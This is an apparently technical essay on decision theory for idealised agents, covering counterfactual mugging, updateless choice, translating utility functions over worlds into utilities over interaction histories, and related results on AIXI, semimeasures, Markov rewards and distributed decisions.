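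An agent with r(x) = x² would refuse the free 80% test. Without it, the agent chooses C and gets 7 for certain. After a result of "state 1", it would choose A, which has risk-weighted value 7.35. After "state 2" it would stay with C, since B is now worth only 5.29 to it. Taking the test therefore leads to a payoff of 0 with probability 0.08, 7 with probability 0.44 and 10 with probability 0.48. The chance of getting at least 7 is 0.92, so the test is worth

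0.92² × 7 + 0.48² × 3 = 6.62,

which is less than 7.

Campbell-Moore and Salow use an example that many people find more natural. A lottery has 100 tickets. Option L1 pays $1,000 on every ticket. Option L2 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Many people prefer the safety of L1. They may also prefer $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 over $1,000 on tickets 1 to 11 if the other tickets pay nothing. These preferences, named after the economist Maurice Allais, are inconsistent with expected utility theory. Buchak's rule with r(x) = x² allows them. If utility equals dollars, it values L1 at 1,000 and L2 at about 990. An agent that learned it held one of tickets 1 to 11 would switch to L2. The options pay the same on all other tickets, so finding out first amounts to choosing L2. Since the agent prefers L1, it would rather not find out.

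In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which for these agents can outweigh the possible gains. She also distinguishes what is rational for getting what one wants from what is rational for having accurate beliefs, so avoiding the evidence could still be irrational in the second sense. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue, however, that if her kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable even when accuracy is the only goal. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject risk-avoidance.

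The refusal also depends on how the agent makes plans. If it could commit itself to choosing C whatever the test showed, taking the test would not leave it worse off. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the theorem holds again, somewhat trivially, for agents that stick to plans made in advance. But the agent in the calculation above expects to abandon such a plan after seeing "state 1".

### Counterfactual mugging

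In a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*, sticking to a plan made in advance pays much more. A highly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The predictor now explains all this, shows the agent that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. Taking the predictor to be perfect and utility to equal dollars:

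| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse after tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that conditions on its total evidence refuses to pay. This holds under both causal and evidential decision theory, because after the coin lands tails, paying neither causes the agent to receive the $10,000 nor is evidence that it will. But before the toss, the same agent would rate paying as better than refusing by $4,950.

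This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that seeing the evidence doesn't change the payoffs. Here it does, because what the agent receives after heads depends on what it would do after seeing tails. If the predictor kept the coin covered and asked a conditioning agent to agree to pay on tails, the agent would agree. It would even give up part of the expected $4,950 to keep the coin covered.

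This conflict cannot arise in the agent model used so far, because the program q responds only to actions the agent takes. The prior expected utility of a policy is then a sum with one term for each complete history, and each term depends only on what the policy does in that history. An agent can maximise the sum by conditioning on its history and choosing the best continuation, as in backward induction. Modelling the predictor requires an environment that responds to the agent's whole policy, including what the agent would do in histories that don't occur. The payoff after heads then depends on the choice after tails, so the sum no longer splits into terms that can be maximised separately.

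### Choosing a policy from the prior

Wei Dai proposed a theory for such cases in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes the world as one or more programs, which may contain the agent's own decision procedure as a subroutine. The agent has preferences over the complete runs of these programs, so its utility function is over worlds. When the agent receives an input, it considers what would happen in all the runs for each output its procedure could give to that input. It then chooses the output that leads to the best runs overall. The theory is called updateless because the agent does not use the input to change the weight of any run.

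In the mugging, the coin lands heads in one program and tails in another, and each program has weight 1/2. Both contain the agent's answer to the request for $100. The answer determines the prediction in the heads program and whether the money is collected in the tails program. If the agent outputs "pay", the heads run is worth +10,000 and the tails run is worth −100. If it outputs "refuse", both runs are worth 0. Paying has the higher weighted average, so the agent pays.

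In 2010 Dai revised the proposal so that the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and uses its input only to look up what the policy prescribes. He had noticed a problem with two copies of an agent, one labelled 1 and the other labelled 2. Each must pick A or B, and they win $10 each if they pick differently. A copy that considers only the output for its own label has no way to settle what the other one will do. An agent that chooses a policy can pick "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2". In the notation used above, the updateless agent picks the policy π that maximises

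Σ ρ(q) · U(the run of q when the agent follows π).

This agent still uses its evidence, because its policy can depend on what it observes. In the guard's case it makes the same choices as before. But it doesn't replace ρ(q) with P(q | E).

Those who defend conditioning reply that the agent has seen the coin, so it knows that it will not get the $10,000 and that paying makes the actual course of events $100 worse. They can agree that it would have been good to be the sort of agent that pays. A conditioning agent that heard about the game before the toss would want to bind itself to paying, just as the causal agent in the last section signed a contract against taking both boxes. But a reason to acquire a disposition beforehand need not be a reason to act on it afterwards. David Lewis made a similar point about Newcomb's problem, saying that people who take one box leave with a million because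 the predictor arranged to reward irrationality.

Supporters of updateless choice answer that a theory is defective if agents that follow it would want to commit in advance to acting against it. But this argument doesn't support all of Dai's theory. An agent that commits on Monday has a reason to pay if a coin tossed on Tuesday lands tails. It has no such reason if the coin was tossed on Sunday and the agent already knew when it committed that the coin had landed tails, but a fully updateless agent would pay then too. The updateless agent also needs a prior to choose by, and it isn't clear how much of what it knows that prior should leave out. If the predictor used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, the agent could work out the digit. To justify paying, it would have to give weight to a course of events in which arithmetic came out differently.

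The disagreement also depends on what the agent values. Suppose the heads program and the tails program both run, and the agent cares about both runs equally. When it sees tails, it learns which run it is in, but this gives it no reason to care less about the other one. Paying costs $100 in one run and secures $10,000 in the other, so it is worthwhile even after the agent has seen the coin. If only one program runs, or if the agent cares only about its own run, the $10,000 is not part of anything it values, and the argument for paying has to rest on the advantages of having been committed to paying.

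## Can a utility function over worlds be rewritten over interaction histories?

An agent that values worlds can still base its actions only on its interaction history. In the agent model used so far, its utility function can be rewritten as one over histories if the agent has a fixed prior, takes finitely many actions and has bounded utilities. The rewritten function depends on the prior, and outside this model such a function does not always exist.

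### Averaging over the worlds behind a history

Take an agent with prior ρ and a utility function over worlds U(q, a₁…aₘ). For each complete history h, let

u(h) = Σ P(q | h) · U(q, a₁…aₘ),

where a₁ to aₘ are the actions in h and the sum runs over programs. This is the average utility of the worlds that could lie behind the history, weighted by their probability given that history. It is the induced history utility, and backward induction already computes it as its first step. More generally, if w is a world and U may also depend on the record, u(h) = Σ P(w | h) · U(w, h).

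Every policy π has the same expected utility under u as under U:

1. Under U, the policy's expected utility is Σ ρ(q) · U(q, the actions π takes in q).
2. Each program produces exactly one history with π, so one can sort the programs into groups by the history they produce.
3. Let P(h | π) be the total prior weight of the group for history h. Each program in the group has prior weight ρ(q) = P(h | π) · P(q | h).
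4. Substitute this into the sum and take P(h | π) outside each group. What remains inside is u(h), so the total is Σ P(h | π) · u(h), the policy's expected utility under u.

This is the law of total expectation, by which an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size.

Step 3 works because P(q | h) is the same for every policy that can produce h. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a general updating formula that doesn't include the policy and also covers environments that respond at random. Once the history lists the actions, the agent learns nothing more about the environment from knowing what rule selected them. This also holds if the agent acts at random, because the probability of its choices multiplies every program's weight equally and cancels out.

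For AIXI's prior, the induced history utility is

u(h) = [Σ U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))] / [Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))],

with both sums over the programs that produce h. The numerator is the bracket at the centre of Mennen's variant of AIXI. The denominator is easy to forget, but an agent that uses u multiplies it by the probability of the history, so without the denominator it would count the programs' weights twice. Locking the vault would then be worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the guard instead of 0.9.

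For a finite lifetime, Mennen's variant makes the same choices as Heinisch's agent with the utility function u above. So it doesn't make any new behaviour possible, but it lets the modeller state the goal separately from the prior.

### The guard's utility function, rewritten

The guard values the diamond being in the vault at 1 and its absence at 0. Its induced history utility has three entries:

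| History | What may have happened | u if "no thief" has prior 0.3 | u if "no thief" has prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, diamond on screen | Diamond stayed | 1 | 1 |
| Lock, empty vault on screen | Safecracker took it | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph, diamond on screen | Diamond stayed only if no thief came | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the original prior, locking is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the photograph is worth 0.3, the same as under U.

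An observation-only function can't do this in general, because it must assign the same utility to both histories that show a diamond on the screen. Suppose the guard can also throw the diamond out of the window, after which the screen shows an empty vault. A guard that values the diamond prefers locking to the photograph, and the photograph to throwing the diamond away. Let x be the utility of seeing a diamond and y the utility of seeing an empty vault. Locking has higher expected utility than the photograph only if 0.9x + 0.1y > x, which means y > x. The photograph has higher utility than throwing the diamond away only if x > y. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. With only the two original actions, x = 0.3 and y = 6.3 would work, but seeing an empty vault would then have 21 times the utility of seeing a diamond.

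The last column of the table is for a guard in a quieter town, where no thief comes with probability 0.8 and the two kinds of thief have probability 0.1 each. This guard has the same goal as before, but the last entry in its u has to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The change matters if, say, the lock is jammed and the guard has to choose between putting up the photograph and selling the diamond, and the owner rates a sale at 0.5. If the guard still used the old table, it would sell, although by its own beliefs and the owner's values it should leave the diamond where it is.

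Learning doesn't require a change of this kind. If the guard reads the police bulletin, its histories become longer, and each has its own entry. The photograph is worth 1/6 in a history with a warning and 1/3 in one without. Both numbers come from the prior the guard had before it read anything, and their weighted average is 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.3. The same u therefore works whatever the guard learns from its own history, but not for a guard that starts with a different prior.

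### From histories back to worlds

Going the other way is simple. A program and a sequence of actions determine a history, so any utility over histories u gives a utility over worlds:

U(q, a₁…aₘ) = u(the history that q produces in response to a₁…aₘ).

This U ignores everything about the world except the record the agent ends up with.

Converting a utility function over worlds into one over histories and back does not, in general, recover the original. The guard's U assigns 1, 0 and 0 to the three worlds with a photograph over the lens. The guard's u assigns 0.3 to their shared history, so converting u back into a function over worlds assigns 0.3 to all three. The original and the copy give the photograph the same expected utility under the prior used to make the copy. Under the quiet town's prior, the original gives it 0.8, while the copy still gives it 0.3.

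For the same reason, one can't work out an agent's goal from its u alone. The entry of 0.3 could belong to a guard that cares about the diamond and fears thieves, or to one that doesn't care about the diamond after dark and mildly dislikes taping things to cameras.

### Worlds that depend on the whole policy

The derivation assumes that the world responds only to actions the agent actually takes. Suppose instead that a predictor who knows the agent's policy tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A or button B. The predictor funds a distant charity if the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way. The agent's utility is 1 if the charity gets the money and 0 otherwise, but the agent never finds out whether it did.

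| Policy | Button after heads | Button after tails | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | 1 |
| Always B | B | B | 1 |
| A, then B if tails | A | B | 0 |
| B, then A if tails | B | A | 0 |

There are four histories: heads and A, heads and B, tails and A, and tails and B. The two constant policies, "always A" and "always B", together produce each history once, and so do the two mixed policies. Under any utility function over histories, the expected utilities of the constant policies therefore have the same sum as those of the mixed policies. But the agent values each constant policy at 1 and each mixed policy at 0, so no utility function over histories can even rank the four policies correctly.

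The method fails at step 3. After "heads and A", the charity has certainly received the money if the agent's policy is "always A" and certainly hasn't if its policy is the mixed one, so no single value of P(w | h) is correct for both policies. The counterfactual mugging doesn't have this problem, because the agent sees the $10,000 and its history records the payment. A modeller can make the translation work by letting u depend on the policy as well as the history, but then u is no longer a utility function over histories.

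*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes policy-dependent environments as a challenge to a standard assumption of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. It summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action. In these environments, such agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and they may never find the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best to an agent that is already following it. Taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because if the agent always does this, the opaque box is nearly always full and taking both boxes would seem to add $1,000.

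### Agents that forget

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the history a sufficient statistic about the past, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to what comes next, and says that the general problem has no simpler one. An agent that forgets part of its history may therefore lose information it needs to translate a utility function over worlds into one over histories.

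If a guard remembers by morning only what is on the screen, "diamond on screen" can result from either locking the vault or taping up the photograph. The average utility of the worlds consistent with that record then depends on the guard's policy. It is 1 if the guard always locks the vault, 0.3 if it always tapes up the photograph, and about 0.63 if it decides by a fair coin toss. So the shorter record has no induced utility that holds for every policy.

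The translation still works if u takes the complete history, including the parts the agent has forgotten. A forgetful policy is just one that gives the same action after any histories the agent can't tell apart, so the derivation covers it. But the agent can no longer calculate u(h) from memory alone, because it would have to estimate its forgotten actions.

### Histories that end before the world does

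A history may end before the world does. Suppose the owner wants the diamond to be in the vault ten years from now, but the guard may die tonight. A program q can describe all ten years, so U can still be applied. The induced utility can be too, provided that u is defined on histories that end early and the early ending counts as evidence. If robbers kill guards more often than illness does, a history that ends at midnight makes it less likely that the diamond is still there.

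AIXI's reward sum doesn't assign a separate value to death. A semimeasure, such as the universal prior, is a distribution whose probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is called the semimeasure loss. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if this loss were the probability of entering a state it can never leave, where its reward is always 0.

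This fixes the value of death at 0, regardless of the other rewards. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can reverse them. Suppose staying alive gives a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that knows this will avoid an action that is certain to kill it. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the reward for staying alive to −0.5, and the same agent will choose death. A utility function over worlds avoids this reversal because it also assigns a number to the worlds in which the agent dies. Adding a constant to U adds the same constant to u for every history, including those that end when the agent dies.

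Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI grows more confident of surviving the longer it lives, since each new percept eliminates the programs that would have stopped by then. Its estimated probability of dying at the next step tends to 0 even if the true probability doesn't. But it may keep believing that an action it has never tried would kill it.

### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter ask how to interpret the missing probability once AIXI can have any continuous utility function over histories. They can't drop the programs that stop sending percepts, because no algorithm can identify all of them.

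Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories if its missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. The value of a policy is its expected utility under that distribution.

They suggest that one can equally read a program that stops as a hypothesis that has run out of predictions. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation of the history. The semimeasure stands for a credal set, a whole set of probability distributions that share out the missing amount in different ways. For utilities that are never negative, Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by the Choquet integral

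∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. For an ordinary distribution this is the expected utility. For a semimeasure of this kind, it is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the credal set gives, so the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

Suppose the possible utilities are 1 and 4, and the semimeasure assigns 0.2 to the first and 0.5 to the second, with 0.3 missing. A utility of at least 1 is certain, so ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 1. It is 0.5 for b between 1 and 4. The integral is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, the same as the expected utility if all the missing probability is assigned to the utility of 1.

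Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with a "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent takes action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value. With death worth nothing:

- always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1;
- always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^(−t).

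So the agent should play it safe. With the Choquet integral, the answer depends on which rewards are possible. If a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation after the predictions stop is 0 forever, and always taking action 2 is still worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the integral matches AIXI's usual value function when rewards can be 0 but never negative.

In the perilous environment, however, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The predictions stop at step t with probability 2^(−t), and a reward of 1 from then on has a value of 2^(1−t). These cases add another 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter say only that the integral is greater than 2/3, but it equals 4/3, which is more than the safe policy's value of 1. An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance therefore takes the action that an agent expecting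 death would avoid.

A utility function over worlds can settle this case. Suppose the rewards are sacks of grain that the agent delivers to a village. If the village gets nothing after the agent dies, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If someone else delivers one sack at every step after the agent dies, the same policy is worth 4/3. The value that the induced history utility gives the broken-off history therefore depends on what happens in the world afterwards, and neither 0 nor the value of the worst continuation is the default.

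This requires that a program that stops describes a world. If the program is only a predictor that has failed, there is no world to apply U to. The derivation also adds up the contributions of separate histories, and Choquet values don't add up this way. Suppose heads and tails each have probability 1/4 and the remaining 1/2 is missing. A prize of 1 on heads is worth 1/4, and so is a prize of 1 on tails, but the two together guarantee a prize and are worth 1.

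Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet integral always equals an ordinary expected utility in which each finite history has the value of its worst continuation. Anyone who accepts the death interpretation can therefore reproduce the pessimistic agent by choosing those values. The reverse doesn't hold, since a modeller may want to rate an early end above the worst possible continuation. The pessimistic values have a computational advantage. If programs can approximate both u and the probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This fails in general under the death interpretation with negative rewards.

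They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also don't think that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and they mention that the remaining probabilities could instead be rescaled to add up to 1. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

### Lives without a last step

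Hutter's long-lived AIXI looks ahead to a horizon that moves over time. A sum of rewards can be cut off at the horizon, but computing U requires the agent's complete sequence of actions, including those beyond the horizon. Mennen therefore extends the look-ahead to infinity. His agent chooses the action that leaves the highest supremum of value over the policies still available, whether or not any single policy reaches it.

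An agent that does this may put off acting forever, like the one whose button yields more the later it is pressed. Mennen avoids this by assuming that U is bounded and that, within each program, action sequences that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. He proves that the agent then achieves the highest value. Without the second assumption, the agent could instead choose a policy at the start whose value is within some tiny amount of the highest, and follow it from then on.

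Wyeth and Hutter put their continuity condition on histories, which is not equivalent to Mennen's condition. Suppose an agent wants a lamp never to flash but cannot affect it. In one possible environment the lamp never flashes, and in the others it first flashes at step 1, step 2 and so on. Each environment has a fixed utility, 1 if the lamp never flashes and 0 otherwise, so Mennen's condition holds. But for any n, a history in which the lamp first flashes after n steps has utility 0, and one in which it never flashes has utility 1, although the two agree for the first n steps. The induced utility function over histories is therefore not continuous, even though a best policy exists, since every policy is equally good. Continuity over histories guarantees a best policy, but requiring it would exclude some translated utility functions that have a best policy anyway.

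### Unbounded utilities

If there is no limit to how good a history can be, an agent with a universal prior may be unable to compare policies at all. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc considers a utility function over infinite sequences of percepts. He assumes that a program can find percepts that guarantee a utility above any given number. The prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower limit that a program can calculate from the environment's description. The argument then runs as follows:

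1. For any number N that a program can output, there is an environment that sends percepts worth at least N, and its description is easy to construct from that program.
2. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. No computable function stays above B(n) for ever, because short programs can specify enormous numbers.
3. The prior probabilities of the matching environments shrink no faster than some computable function allows.
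4. So for infinitely many n, there is an environment whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't have a finite total.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded below as well as above, it is undefined.

Heinisch points out that if the agent looks only finitely many steps ahead and there are finitely many possible percepts, expected utility stays finite even if u has no upper limit, because there are only finitely many histories to average over. Under the same conditions, the expected value of a utility over worlds can be infinite, because infinitely many programs can produce the same history. For example, an agent with a universal prior might value each diamond in a vault it will never see at 1. Some short programs fill the vault with more diamonds than their low probability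 can offset, so the average over worlds is infinite even for a single history. De Blanc's theorem covers only utilities that the percepts determine, and he notes that for others the answer depends on the function, so moving from histories to worlds doesn't by itself solve the problem.

Unbounded utilities can also break the translation when every u(h) is finite. Suppose a sealed box holds a gain or a loss of size 2ⁿ, where size 2ⁿ has probability 2^(−n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gains and losses are equally likely. Each possible gain contributes +1/2 to the expected utility and each possible loss contributes −1/2, so the total depends on the order of addition and the expectation under U doesn't exist. An agent that learns only the size gives every history utility 0, so its expected utility is 0. A second agent is told if the box holds a gain of 2. Otherwise it learns n and that the box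 holds either a loss of 2ⁿ or a gain of 2ⁿ⁺¹. Each of these pairs also averages 0, but the gain of 2 has probability 1/4, so this agent's expected utility is 1/2. The agents have the same U and the same prior, and neither can affect the box, so their expected utilities differ only because their histories group the worlds differently.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, such as a prior that excludes some computable environments, or a utility function that no program can compute. One such function values a sequence of percepts by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite. Heinisch suggests letting utilities be infinite and comparing them in the Levi-Civita field, a number system with infinite and infinitesimal quantities that a computer can approximate. De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the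 simplest option. If U is bounded, every sum in the derivation has the same total whatever the order of its terms, and the two agents with the sealed box would agree.

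## Which kind of utility function is simpler to specify?

If a modeller can rewrite a utility function over worlds as one over histories, it may seem easier to write one over histories from the start. A reader proposed this in a comment on Soares's 2015 report. The reader argued that an agent has to decide from its own history, so someone has to approximate its values from that history anyway and may as well call the approximation its values. The proposal used a function V, which anyone with a goal in mind could define. V takes the history so far and returns a reward for the latest step. An agent's score in an environment is the sum of these rewards, and its overall score gives more weight to shorter environments.

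Soares agreed that the agent has only its observations and its prior to go on, but he objected to how the right V would be found. To reward an agent for real diamonds, V would have to work out the likely state of the outside world from the observations, a prior and knowledge of how the agent behaves, then count the diamonds in it. He replied that this would be "most of an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities) and no longer a value function. He was happy for the reader to call this work "picking the right value function", as long as the work was done.

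Both accepted that a suitable V exists. They disagreed about how much of the problem this leaves unsolved, and part of that disagreement is about description length.

### Comparing description lengths

Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f, in some fixed programming language whose programs mark their own ends. Suppose for now that the agent's prior ρ covers finitely many environments, so that a program can compute everything involved. A program for the induced history utility u can then consist of a program for U, a program for ρ and a short routine that averages U over the environments consistent with a history. So

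K(u) ≤ K(U) + K(ρ) + c,

where c is the length of the averaging routine.

This is only an upper bound. The guard's u has three entries, 1, 0 and 0.3, and listing them is shorter than writing out the prior. But suppose the guard looks after 50 vaults, each with its own independent probability of theft, stated to eight binary digits. U can still be one line, "a point for every diamond still in its vault". The value of u for a history with a photograph over one lens depends on the probability of theft from that vault, so anyone with the program for u can recover all 50 probabilities. If they follow no pattern, the program needs about 400 bits to encode them.

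So Soares was right about V on its own. A history utility that tracks real diamonds contains whatever part of the world-model bears on diamonds the agent can't see. However, the agent already has that model. Even an agent that uses u needs ρ to work out how probable each history is. If the program for u can call the agent's own prior, the bound becomes

K(u | ρ) ≤ K(U) + c,

where the bar means that the program gets ρ for free. For a complete agent, which consists of a prior and a utility function, writing the utility over histories adds at most a constant. The "most of an AGI" inside V is a second copy of something the agent has to contain anyway.

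Specifying U therefore spares the designer a second copy of the probabilities, which matters most when the probabilities in ρ change. If a new crime survey revises all 50, the designer has to update ρ but can leave U alone, whereas a u with the old probabilities written into it would need 50 corrections. The designer could avoid this by having u call whatever prior the agent currently has, but then the fixed part of the goal is U plus an averaging routine, so the designer has specified a utility function over worlds anyway.

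Neither version makes the program for U short. "A diamond in its vault" takes one line only because the example labels its worlds that way, and finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program is much harder. Defining utility over histories doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the obvious program for u contains a program for U.

A designer who cares only about the agent's choices can sometimes use a much shorter function. If u is 1 for locking the vault and seeing a diamond, and 0 for everything else, the original guard correctly locks the vault. This u contains no probabilities, but its value for the photograph is 0 however likely a theft is. If the lock jams and the designer adds an entry of 0.5 for selling the diamond, the guard in the quiet town will wrongly sell it, as it would with the old table.

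### Goals about the agent's own record

When the goal is about what the agent experiences, as AIXI's is, the history version is shorter. The equivalent utility over worlds, U′, has to run the program q to obtain the history before it can apply u, so

K(U′) ≤ K(u) + c′,

where c′ is the length of the instruction to run q. There is no term for the prior here. In the worst case, writing a history goal over worlds costs a constant, while writing a world goal over histories can cost a copy of the prior. This asymmetry is a good argument for worlds if the utility function has to stand alone, and a weak one if it can use the agent's prior.

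In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine when a goal over histories reduces to something even simpler. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories. If the preference satisfies the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function over histories represents it. The axioms require that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences don't run in a circle. They also require that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't reverse their order, and that for any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is equally good.

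Such a utility can always be split into a reward for each step. The reward for a new step is the utility of the history with that step minus the utility without it. The reader's step-by-step V is therefore as general as a single score for the whole history. But, as Bowling and colleagues point out, this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent or an observer would need a complete memory to compute it.

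A Markov reward depends only on the latest action and observation. With two actions and two observations, a table of Markov rewards has 4 entries, whereas there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, histories of 20 steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when it satisfies a fifth axiom as well. The utility then obeys

u(t, followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

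where t is the first step, r(t) is its reward and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount on everything that follows.

Some simple goals fail this condition. Suppose the diamond's owner loses 1 for each night the screen shows an empty vault, and another 1 whenever this happens two nights running. The sequences "diamond, empty" and "empty, diamond" are then both worth −1. If we add an empty night to the start of each, a sum of nightly scores, discounted or not, must still value them equally, because the first night is the same and the remaining nights are worth the same. But to the owner, "empty, diamond, empty" is worth −2 and "empty, empty, diamond" is worth −3. No Markov reward can express this goal, although it takes only one sentence to state over histories.

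Bowling and colleagues also consider goals that belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does. For example, the owner could open the vault every morning and send the guard a reward of 1 if the diamond is there. Although the goal is about the diamond, the guard's utility function could then be just the sum of rewards, because the owner checks the vault. But the owner doesn't observe everything either. If someone had swapped the diamond for a good fake, the owner would send the same reward, so a reward that tracks real diamonds would again require someone to weigh up what may have happened out of sight.

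### When the prior is universal

For an agent like AIXI, a second copy of the prior would take up little space, because specifying the universal prior requires only a universal machine and a one-line rule for weighting programs. The agent learns about things like vaults and thieves from its history, which u already receives as input, rather than from the prior.

However, no program computes this prior. Computing u(h) requires the weights of all the programs that produce h, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce the next observation. Taken literally, K(ρ) is therefore infinite and the bound is trivial. If U is bounded and computable, a program can still approximate u(h) by running more environments for longer and revising its estimate. The estimates converge to the right value, but the program cannot compute how close they are. The inequality still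 holds if programs that converge in this way count as descriptions.

The sum of rewards doesn't have this problem, because a one-line program can compute it from the history alone. AIXI is still uncomputable, because choosing an action requires the probability of each history. A simple sentence can also describe a U that isn't computable. An example is "the lamp never flashes", since no program can decide in general whether another program will ever make the lamp flash.

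### Decisions made on different inputs

The comparison so far has been about one agent with one record, but John Wentworth's case for utility functions over worlds starts from systems in which many decisions are made separately. *Distributed Decisions* describes friends who want to watch a film together. One checks Netflix while another looks through a pile of DVDs. The second doesn't find the film and, not having heard about the first search, checks Netflix too. An agent with one central store of knowledge would not check twice, but each friend acted sensibly given what they knew. In a company, a cashier and an advertising editor likewise act on different information.

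The mathematical version is in *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*. Decision i receives an input fᵢ(w), which depends on the world w, and nothing else. The system as a whole picks a rule for each decision so as to maximise Σ P(w) · U(A, w), where A stands for all the actions together. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take one decision and one value o that its input might have.
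2. The action for that value makes a difference only in worlds where fᵢ(w) = o. The terms for all other worlds stay the same, so they can be dropped.
3. What is left is P(o) times the expected utility given o. Since P(o) doesn't depend on the action, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility given o.

Each decision therefore conditions on its own input, even if nobody combines the inputs. Step 2 fails in problems like Newcomb's, where a choice made on one input can affect worlds with a different input. The result is also only a necessary condition. For example, two friends who want to go to the same cinema may each be right to go to the worse one, given that the other friend is going there.

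Wentworth gets the probabilities P(w) from a weaker assumption, that the system is Pareto-optimal across worlds. This means that no other set of choices does at least as well in every world and better in some. He concludes that the system maximises some weighted sum over worlds, and he interprets the weights as probabilities. This conclusion needs a further condition, such as the system being able to randomise. Suppose act A yields 10 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, act B yields the reverse, and act C yields 4 in both. C is Pareto-optimal among these acts because A and B each do worse than C in one world. But for any weights that sum to 1, either A or B has a weighted sum of at least 5, while C's is 4. If the system can randomise, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, because a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5 in each world.

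#### Ten worlds and 64 combinations

If an agent makes only one decision, we can replace U with a utility function over actions and inputs, namely the expected utility given the input. Wentworth accepts that the agent's behaviour then gives no reason to say it cares about worlds rather than inputs. If the agent makes many decisions, the replacement must be a function of all their inputs together. He suggests that these inputs can contain more bits than the world itself, so a function of the world would be the more efficient description.

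A commenter tried to illustrate this with 10 worlds and three inputs that can each take four values, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of inputs, more than the number of worlds. The commenter later marked the numbers in the example as wrong. The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't support the claim. Each world determines all three inputs, so at most 10 of the 64 combinations can occur, and a utility function over those needs at most 10 rows. With ten inputs there would be over a million combinations, but still at most 10 could occur.

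The commenter also counts policies. With two actions, there are 2⁶⁴ ways to assign an action to each combination of values, but only 2¹² = 4,096 ways for three decisions to respond to their own four values. The second number covers every way of making the distributed decisions, and it is smaller because each decision depends only on its own input. The difference therefore doesn't support the commenter's suggestion that some of these ways don't maximise any conditional expected utility. Each of the 4,096 is optimal under a utility function that counts how many decisions follow it.

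The suggestion is correct if U has to score an action the same way whichever decision produced it. Wentworth said that he had no example to prove this, but two decisions are enough. Suppose two guards have identical diamonds in identical vaults, and the same thief, if there is one, will visit both. One guard reads a police bulletin and locks the vault whatever it says. The other reads a weather forecast and goes to the bank whatever it says. If locking is better given every possible bulletin, it is better on average over all worlds, and by the same reasoning, so is going to the bank if it is better given every possible forecast. Each can't be better than the other, so no shared prior and utility function over worlds can make both guards strictly right. A separate utility function for each guard, over that guard's own inputs, can make both strictly right.

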